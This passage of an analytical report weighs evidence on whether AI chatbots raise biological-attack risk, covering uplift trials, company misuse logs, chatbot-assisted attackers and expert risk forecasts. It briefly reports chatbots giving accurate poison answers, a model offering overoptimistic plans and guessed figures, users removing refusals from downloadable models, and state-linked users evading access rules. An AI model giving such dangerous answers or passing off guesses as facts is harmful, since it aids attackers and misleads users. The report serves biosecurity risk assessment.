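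On the eighth test, people without AI scored slightly higher than people with it, 58.2% against 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed AI's advantage in finding information. If they are right, AI helps novices less once they have a good source, and some of its help comes from replacing a skilled literature search. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the test's instructions and the models refused some requests.

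Models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices must have rejected some good advice or failed to ask for it. The models' safeguards seem to have been a small obstacle, since 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of having difficulty with them. But some users may have had difficulty without reporting it, and companies have changed their safeguards since then.

The two studies used models of the same generation, so better AI can't explain why the gains were larger on a computer. A mistake in the laboratory can ruin weeks of later work, while a wrong answer on a test affects only that question. Without a test to supply the question, a novice at the bench also has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out what to ask. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly, and it would be a mistake to apply the factor of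 4.16 to a person's chance of making a weapon.

### Newer models without a newer trial

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The first trial's results came out six months after its last session, and companies had released several stronger models by then. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a new trial about every six months, independent of the companies' release schedules. It identifies a shortage of people who can run such trials as the main obstacle, ahead of cost.

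Other evidence about recent models is mixed. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published procedure to their own experiment, and asked nine AI models to do the same. The best, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Both sides of the tacit-knowledge dispute accept that people take a long time to learn this skill. The scores suggest that models can help with it but are still unreliable. They don't show whether the models' mistakes would ruin an experiment or only make it less efficient.

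AI companies publish test results in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic tested how well people could plan virology work on paper with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, gives average scores of 0.27 for people without a model and 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview. The plans made with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an earlier model. If one such failure is enough to stop a project, a plan can improve a great deal and still not work.

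Anthropic asked experts to rate Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0. With so few raters, one person's standards can change the result considerably.

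Anthropic's testers also found that the model's assessments of plans were too optimistic and that some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it usually caught these errors, but others kept working from them. This agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that a novice can't recognise bad advice, and it could explain why the people in the 2025 trial used the wrong materials so often. It also suggests that the same model may help a trained biologist more than a beginner, at least until its errors become rare.

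In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the general biologists' plans from those of specialists in plant disease. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the AI model. Every team used the model, so the exercise did not test that belief. The Active Site trial is a reason for caution, because participants without AI increasingly overestimated how much it would have helped them.

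OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both "High" for biological and chemical capability. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) describes a test in which the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work alone. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so it is more relevant to a state program than to a lone novice. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning. Two outside experts found the model weak at devising new biological threats. This is reassuring about novel weapons, but much less so about known ones.

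SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. Anthropic's biologists likewise rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor. AI's abilities in biology have therefore changed less with the latest releases than over the whole year and a half since the Active Site trial, so researchers who want to repeat that trial have little reason to wait for the next model.

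### Volunteers and covert programs

Even a perfect repeat would study volunteers in a legal laboratory. Some differences between their situation and a covert group's would skew the results one way, and others would skew them the other way.

| Condition | Trial volunteers | Covert group | Likely effect on the trial's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and materials | Researchers supply them | The group has to provide its own | Too high |
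| Secrecy | None needed | Constant | Too high |
| Scope | Separate tasks, some simplified | One continuous project | Too high |
| Time | 156 hours over eight weeks | Often months or years | Too low |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus | Enough to risk prison or death | Too low |
| Colleagues | None | Sometimes several, with different skills | Too low for groups |

These conditions affect the success rate with and without AI, so they don't necessarily change uplift, which depends on how the two compare. If secrecy halved everyone's chance of success, the ratio between the groups would stay the same. The ratio would change if AI were especially good or bad at the parts of a project that the trial left out. GovAI says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

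The trial most closely resembles the situation of a lone actor with no one to ask. AI might help an organised group less, because its members can advise each other, or it might help more, because people with some university training can ask better questions and judge the answers. Aum Shinrikyo had such people, but the trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so it can't show how much AI would have helped them.

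A longer trial could also have either widened or closed the gap between the groups. AI users were ahead on most intermediate steps when the trial ended, and another few months might have turned that lead into many more completed projects. Or the internet group might have caught up, in which case AI would mainly have saved time. Finishing sooner would matter little to a patient group that nobody is looking for. But al-Qaeda had only about two years before soldiers ended its program, and speed could decide whether a group in that position finishes at all.

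## What AI companies see in their own logs

AI companies have some evidence about who looks for help with weapons in real life, which laboratory trials can't show. They keep records of many conversations with their chatbots, and they run *classifiers*, software filters that flag or block dangerous subjects. A flagged conversation can reveal a weapons effort long before there is a weapon or a victim, even if the person gives up the next day. Terrorism databases rarely include such people.

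### Five cases and a sweep

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of countries and institutions and does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

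| User | Type of institution | Effect of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a reseller | Civilian and military institutes | Blocked the requests that prompted the investigation |
| One researcher, over several weeks | A credible research institution | Limited the user to weaker models |
| One customer of another reseller | A state-associated disease laboratory | None |
| One researcher | A state-supported research program | Little |
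| One researcher | A national public research program | Little |

The second user, a researcher, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. That is reassuring about this project, but the classifier had kept the researcher from using the strongest models, so the case is poor evidence of what those models could have contributed.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company did not say how many of the others it found concerning. The search is still a better measure than the five cases because it covers a fixed period, whereas Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and says they "aren't typical misuse."

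### Secrecy and its innocent explanations

Anthropic concludes that state actors of concern routinely get around its access rules and use Claude for research with both peaceful and hostile applications, but it does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" and described the cases as state-sponsored, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

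Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons program. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' publication records, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and whether there was other evidence of an active program in the country. The involvement of a military institute is weak evidence, since the American military also studies diseases that threaten its troops. Scientists who hide their identities may be working for a weapons program, but they may also want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked for anonymity, said the cases could be legitimate researchers seeking the help that their American and European colleagues already have.

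Anthropic's findings support Koblentz on secrecy. Anyone who uses Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it has to hide their location, whatever they are working on, and one of the resellers served more than a dozen unrelated customers. This kind of concealment therefore doesn't distinguish hostile users from harmless ones. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep parts of official progress reports vague. That request is harder to explain by regional restrictions, because it would hide information from the reports' readers and not from Anthropic. But a scientist might also ask for vague reports to protect unpublished work.

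Weber and Koblentz may not disagree about the facts. Research can be state-sponsored, as much of the world's biology is, without belonging to a weapons program. But outsiders can't apply Koblentz's tests to institutions that Anthropic has not named. Governments may be able to apply them in the first case, since the company shared its findings on it with authorities.

### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

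OpenAI's equivalent records became public mainly through the Wall Street Journal. In July 2026 it reported, citing sources that included current and former employees of AI companies, that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the findings. OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate enough to be deadly.

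OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police. It said it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the law did not require OpenAI to report the users, and executives had told staff the models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers.

The number is hard to turn into an attempt rate. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder counts them from that summer onward, so the same "hundreds" could cover a few months or about a year. More importantly, asking a question doesn't amount to a serious effort, and the total presumably includes curious teenagers and people testing the system as well as anyone who meant to poison someone. The number is consistent with the view of Righetti's experts that many more people are interested in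 poisons than public incidents suggest, but it doesn't confirm their estimate of how many intend to use them.

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, including some involved in scams, cyberattacks, covert influence and government repression. The company found that these users added AI to "old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities. That finding comes mostly from fraud and propaganda by users who were already capable, so it can't be carried over to biology, where the main worry is about people who lack the necessary skills.

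Google has also published a threat report this year, but Anthropic describes it as tracking attempts to copy AI models. Governments have released little comparable material. In March 2026 August Pfluger, who chairs a counterterrorism subcommittee in the US House of Representatives, was still asking the Government Accountability Office for a comprehensive review of how extremists use new technology, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know how agencies work with technology firms to detect such use. Much of his concern was propaganda and recruitment.

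### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring others. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched explosives in January, according to the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, prosecutors are also said to have claimed that the chatbot helped Bartkus and an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, devise recipes. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) notes that officials did not name the program.

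The Justice Department alleges that Bartkus also had help from Park, who sent him materials, stayed at his home for two weeks and ran experiments with him. ABC News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* describes archived videos, apparently posted by Bartkus, that show an interest in homemade explosives going back at least six years, before ChatGPT existed. Prosecutors also said the two men had plotted for more than a year, so the plan was probably older than the January search. The chatbot may have saved Bartkus time or corrected a mistake, but the public evidence doesn't show that he needed it. A trial might have settled more, but Park died in custody that June, according to the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia's entry *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*.

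ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists other attackers who used chatbots. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 asked ChatGPT about explosives and avoiding the police. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three classmates in May 2025. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI. None of these attackers used a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

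The known case closest to biological weapons is an alleged ricin plot in India. Police in Gujarat arrested a doctor in November 2025, and Inc., citing the Indian Express, reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. According to an India Today account on Magzter, officers acting on a tip-off stopped his car, found pistols and then came upon the suspected poison plot, so the chat history did not expose him. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, regards the case as a sign that it is still hard to turn an interest in toxins into a usable weapon. The case is weak evidence for that, because the arrest cut the effort short. It is also weak evidence that AI helped, because a chat history shows what a person asked and not what they could do afterwards.

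Pearl thinks chatbots have so far given attackers mostly general advice and encouragement. For example, members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for an attack. Pearl suspects a good book would have helped them just as much. Attackers with chat histories will become more common even if AI gives them no uplift, because people are using chatbots more. To learn anything from the trend, investigators would have to compare attackers with similar people who didn't attack anyone.

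### What the logs leave out

A company sees only what happens on its own service, and users often move between several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who abuse its models usually combine them with other tools, and sometimes with other companies' models. Anthropic found the same among users developing conventional weapons. A Chinese defence researcher ran a model on a private network alongside Claude. A group in Yemen had already built missile simulation software that did not depend on Claude.

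AI companies have no record of how people use models that run on private machines. Pearl notes that cheap models with downloadable weights may eventually match today's leading models, and that people can modify them to remove refusals. If careful users move to such models first, careless ones will make up a growing share of the users in company logs. Anthropic says of its own service that a user who openly states a wish to do harm is probably unsophisticated, while a capable one can make each request look like ordinary science.

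Classifiers miss some cases and flag many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask a chatbot about biology in a year and 100 of them are working on a weapon. A classifier that catches 90% of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be working on a weapon. Human reviewers can reduce the false alarms, but they face Koblentz's problem of judging a stranger's purpose from part of that person's work. In three of Anthropic's five cases, the classifier did little because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were scientists doing something else.

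Companies also decide what to publish. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for releasing its findings but stressed that the release was voluntary. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the US government to review powerful models itself. Such a review would not by itself oblige a company to disclose what its users do after release. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusions, since it restricts its own advanced biology features and its report argues for verified access to such features. A company with a different policy might have selected different cases or none, though this is no reason to doubt the cases Anthropic reported.

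### Faster suspicion

Logs can considerably shorten the time it takes to detect a weapons program. Anthropic's classifier blocked the first group's request in May 2026, the company finished its initial investigation that month, and the public learned of it in September. Known state programs took 16 years or more to prove. But Anthropic has suspected the group since May and still lacks proof. The actual delay may also be longer than a few months, because a laboratory can work for years before anyone there opens an account.

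Anthropic's weapons cases show that a log can record evidence of an event within hours. When the group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and the test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Outside investigators have traditionally reconstructed such programs from public sources and recovered hardware. But Anthropic did not say how soon its staff read the exchange, and a log helps investigators learn of a test sooner only if someone reads it and passes the information on.

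In Palm Springs, nearly four months passed between the January search and the bomb. Public accounts don't show whether the company noticed the search. OpenAI did notice the hundreds of users it banned, but because it didn't report them, the government didn't learn of its suspicions. A ban can also prevent investigators from seeing what a user does next. The operator of the first platform in Anthropic's report returned within days, and what Anthropic saw after that clarified its earlier findings. If the operator had moved to a private model instead, Anthropic could not have seen any further activity.

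### More reports or more attempts

The number of published cases depends on much more than the attempt rate:

published cases = serious efforts × share using a monitored service × share recognised × share published

A company's reports can quadruple while the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose 100 serious efforts begin every year, again an invented figure. If 20% of them involve a monitored chatbot, and the company recognises a quarter of those and publishes them all, it reports five. If 40% involve one the next year and the company recognises half, it reports twenty. False alarms would add to both totals.

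Anthropic's public count of concerning biology cases went from zero to five in one report. At least four of the five came to its attention or ended in bans in May 2026. Four programs are unlikely to have become dangerous in the same month, so the cluster probably reflects when investigators were looking. A fall in reports could also be misleading, because users might have moved elsewhere.

A company could learn more from its counts by repeating the same 30-day sweep every few months, with the same definitions and the same list of institutions. Two companies could also compare results to estimate how many efforts they had both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one company independently found 30 efforts, another found 20, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total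 would be 30 × 20 / 10, or 60. Together the companies would have found 40 of those and missed an estimated 20. People who use one chatbot are probably more likely to use another, which would make this estimate too low. Companies that tip each other off, as Anthropic did in the first case, would have to keep those cases separate, and the method can't count anyone who uses only a private model.

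## Expert forecasts and risk models

Company logs do not yet show how often people attempt an attack, and laboratory trials measure only part of the success rate. Any yearly estimate of the risk of an attack therefore has to come from experts or be built from smaller estimates. Experts have made such forecasts for more than twenty years, and the deadlines in several of those forecasts have passed.

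### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. Eighty-five replied, including former defence secretaries and weapons inspectors. Lugar published their answers in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005).

| Attack | Median, 5 years | Average, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Average, 10 years |
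|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack on much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 40% |

The nuclear question covered an attack anywhere in the world by a government or terrorists, while the others covered only terrorism. For biological and chemical attacks, the questionnaire specified "numerous fatalities" without giving a number, so respondents could have had very different events in mind. The median estimates for a chemical attack are also odd, because 15% over both five and ten years implies no risk in years six to ten.

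*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks had happened by the time of writing, about nine years after the longer deadline. That doesn't prove the experts wrong, because even if the chance of a major biological attack within ten years was 20%, a decade without one was the likely outcome. Suppose someone in 2005 thought that 20% and a sceptic's 2% were equally likely to be right. After ten years without an attack, they should favour the sceptic by only 55 to 45. The absence of an attack refutes only forecasts of 100%, and the survey had at least one, since answers to this question ranged from 0% to 100%.

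In December 2009 the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. But an estimated 10% chance of an attack can be valid even if no attack occurs. If the risks were independent, the four five-year medians together implied about a 52% chance of no attack of any kind.

The ten-year averages look worse because, on the same assumption, they imply only a 20% chance of the quiet decade that followed. This is mild evidence that they were too high, and it is weakened further because the four risks were not independent. A setback for al-Qaeda would have lowered all four. Very high answers also pulled the averages above most of the medians. Booker and colleagues found an unusually large number of answers between 50% and 59%, and some of those people may have written 50% because they had no idea.

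Lugar warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll" and that the four risks should not be combined by formula, since they were not independent. He then suggested a combined risk of up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten, close to the 48% and 67% that the formula gives for the medians.

Booker and colleagues found that most later documents dropped his caveats. Righetti, for example, writes that the experts estimated a 50% chance of an attack within five years, though the experts were not asked about the combined risk. A literature review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a writer who turned the worldwide figures into the chance of an attack on the United States and used the spread of answers to discuss how much the country should spend on defence.

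### The warning about 2013

In December 2008, a commission created by Congress judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*, quotes the forecast's condition: "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency."

The commission thought a biological attack was more likely than a nuclear one. Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says* presented this as a prediction that terrorists were likely to use a biological agent, which is a stronger claim. For example, if the chance of any attack were 55%, made up of 35% for biological weapons and 20% for everything else, a biological attack would be more likely than a nuclear one but would still probably not happen.

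The deadline passed without any such attack, as Mauroni (2014) pointed out a few days later in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*. Mauroni, who directed the US Air Force's Counterproliferation Center, listed only hoaxes and a few abortive attempts with ricin among the biological incidents. If "more likely than not" meant 55% and a sceptic had said 10%, the absence of an attack was twice as probable under the sceptic's forecast. Someone who began equally confident in the two forecasts should therefore now be only 67% confident in the sceptic's.

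The forecast applied only if the world failed to act, which again weakens it as a test, because a defender can reply that the world did act. Mauroni doubted that government policy deserved the credit. He suggested that the campaign against al-Qaeda might have disrupted such plans, or that terrorist groups had never been very interested or very capable. These rival explanations for the rarity of attacks have been part of the debate from the start, and the outcome fits both. According to Discover, the commission had accepted that terrorists lacked the necessary skills but warned that they could recruit scientists. The worry about AI is similar, except that a chatbot would provide the skills instead of a recruited scientist.

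### Righetti's six numbers

Unlike the survey and the commission's one-line forecast, Righetti's 2025 model of lone attackers shows each step of its estimate, so a critic can change one number and see how the result changes. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out anthrax, chemical weapons, state programs and any group as large as Aum Shinrikyo.

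expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × escalation × deaths per epidemic

| Parameter | Meaning | Main basis | Righetti's grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Those with a given education and enough money | Statistics on degrees and wealth | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus under ideal conditions | Expert surveys and judgement | Low |
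| Operational success | Share of those who would also succeed in the real world | Comparison classes and judgement | Medium |
| Willingness | Share who would make a serious attempt in a given year | Comparison classes and judgement | Low |
| Escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | Low |
| Deaths per epidemic | Average toll if it does | History of natural pandemics | High |

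A comparison class is a set of better-documented events that resemble the one in question. To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti used 23 high-value heists, of which 18 (78%) succeeded, and 32 plots against American presidents, of which two (6%) injured their target. Righetti treated these rates as upper and lower limits and estimated about 67% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 26% for everyone else. How closely the heists and plots resemble biological terrorism is a matter of judgement.

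Willingness is even harder to estimate. Publicly listed assassination attempts on American presidents come to about 0.08 per million people a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than such violence, but suspects that the records miss many attempts. The final estimate for biologists with doctorates ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million a year.

Twelve experts in an earlier study estimated that highly skilled people would have a 55% to 75% chance of success in the laboratory, while a larger survey implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates. Righetti chose 20%. The figure for science graduates is 1%, and most of their successes come from people who would keep working for at least a year. AI therefore could not raise the group's average by much without helping those who now give up after a few months.

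### Reworking the estimate by hand

In Righetti's main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises science graduates' laboratory success by ten percentage points, and AI also helps people plan an attack. The Active Site trial found no such gain with mid-2025 AI models, so the scenario describes a possible future finding. The table gives the risk model's central values, and arrows show where the scenario changes them.

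| Input | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

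For the biologists without AI, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 gives 20,100 people who could carry out the whole project. Multiplying by 0.3 in a million and then by 20% gives 0.12% a year. The three groups together come to 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. (Righetti's summary tables label the operational figures as the share "caught or otherwise stopped," but the calculation uses them as the share that succeeds.)

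Operational success doesn't change, even though the scenario includes help with planning. Righetti assumes that the people who newly get through the laboratory stage are less able on average than those who could do so before, and that this roughly cancels the benefit of the planning help.

The scenario changes several other things besides the graduates' laboratory success. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

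| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success doubles | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 1.14% |

The ten-point gain that defines the scenario roughly triples the risk by itself. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption in the last row that graduates and others will try twice as often once the work looks easier. Without that assumption, the estimated risk is about 0.7%. This doubling is a guess that no laboratory trial can test.

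The effects of the two kinds of change also multiply. When Righetti raised only the graduates' chance of laboratory success, to 10%, the median toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. With only their willingness raised, to one attempt per million, it stayed below 33,000. With both raised, it exceeded 100,000.

### Medians, averages and reviewers

Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%, slightly less than the products above. These figures are medians from a simulation that gave each input a range and drew 100,000 random combinations, and such a median need not equal the product of the inputs' central values. For example, if two factors are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6, their medians multiply to 4 and their averages to 9, but the median of the nine possible products is 6.

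For policy, the average matters more than the median. If analysts are unsure which of many possible worlds they live in, the chance of an epidemic next year is the average across those worlds, and a few very dangerous ones can raise it well above the median. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to about 13% with it. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the averages would be roughly 0.35% and 2.6%, more than twice the published medians. The 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths" a year in the two cases are also medians, so the true expected values would be higher.

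The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either of the two risk levels. Escalation is equally uncertain in both cases, and a low value would reduce both risks together, so the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference in the model.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Together they estimated the yearly chance at 0.1% without AI (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). The experts alone estimated 0.2% and 0.6%, a threefold rise compared with Righetti's sevenfold rise. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it appears. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

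### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

A larger survey avoided that influence by asking people who had not seen Righetti's estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

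The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The death threshold is ten times higher than Righetti's, which should lower the estimate, but "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which should raise it.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that AI had already met the condition: OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025, while the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now, because they had been imagining a world in which AI passed the test years later, presumably with many other abilities as well. The early pass may mean that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought.

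A second survey supports that caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast was still 0.3%. The event was nearly the same as in the first survey, but it also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

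These forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but some of that may be conformity, because the forecasters had seen one another's estimates by then.

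Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory study in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Although novices with AI were five times as likely to succeed, the forecast risk only slightly more than doubled, presumably because the forecasters, like Righetti, thought other obstacles would remain.

Experts were also optimistic about safeguards. In the first survey, they put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. They lowered that estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required biology suppliers to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate relies on a forecast of how well these protections would work, which nobody has measured.

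Experts and superforecasters do not always agree so closely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports an older tournament in which experts gave a 1.22% chance (about 0.18% a year) that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the population by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.25% (about 0.04% a year).

Converting all these forecasts to yearly figures makes them look comparable, but each describes a different event.

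| Year | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 2.2% |
| 2008 | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction | At least 13% |
| 2023 or earlier | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the population | 0.04% to 0.18% |
| 2025 | Lone attacker starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 | 0.15%, or 1.05% in the AI scenario |
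| 2025 | Human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes the virology test |

### If most attempts are missing

Suppose the thirtyfold undercount that some experts suspect for ricin applied to everyone in Righetti's model, and that their success rates stayed the same.

| Epidemics per century | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 0.16 | 1.14 | 0.97 | 7 |
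| Thirty times more attempts | 4.9 | 34 | 29 | 7 |

The added risk rises thirtyfold while the ratio stays at seven, so someone who hears only that AI "multiplies the risk by seven" can't tell whether it adds one epidemic a century or twenty-nine.

The lack of any such epidemic on record limits how much this argument can raise the estimate. At 4.9 epidemics a century, we would expect two or three in the past fifty years, and the chance of none would be only about 9%. This calculation assumes a constant rate, which makes the higher figure look less plausible than it should, because fewer people had the skills in the 1970s. Righetti also allowed for some missing attempts when choosing the willingness figures, so multiplying them by thirty partly double-counts that correction.

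If the hidden attempts exist, the lack of known attacks may be better explained by nearly all of them failing. The risk without AI would then still be 0.16 epidemics a century, but it would come from many more attempts with a much lower success rate. If AI raised everyone making these attempts to the success rates in Righetti's scenario, the total would again reach 34 epidemics a century, but the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it would be about 210. This is an extreme case, because the obstacles that defeat hidden attempts today might also defeat many of them with AI.

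### Whether to put numbers on terrorism

Analysts argued about such calculations long before chatbots. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. A formula requires analysts to state their assumptions, but they can still disagree about them, and events this rare seldom provide enough evidence to show whose estimate is wrong.

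*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, called the research on AI and biological risk "nascent" and "often speculative." It argued that a confident answer requires both a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test it. For laboratory work, the Active Site trial has since partly met these requirements. The criticism still applies to willingness and escalation, which researchers cannot test by experiment.

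*Dark Speculation* describes a more basic problem called "deep ambiguity." Analysts can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of, and advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Righetti's figure has this limit by design, since it covers only one route to one kind of disaster. Righetti suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach the scenario's thresholds.

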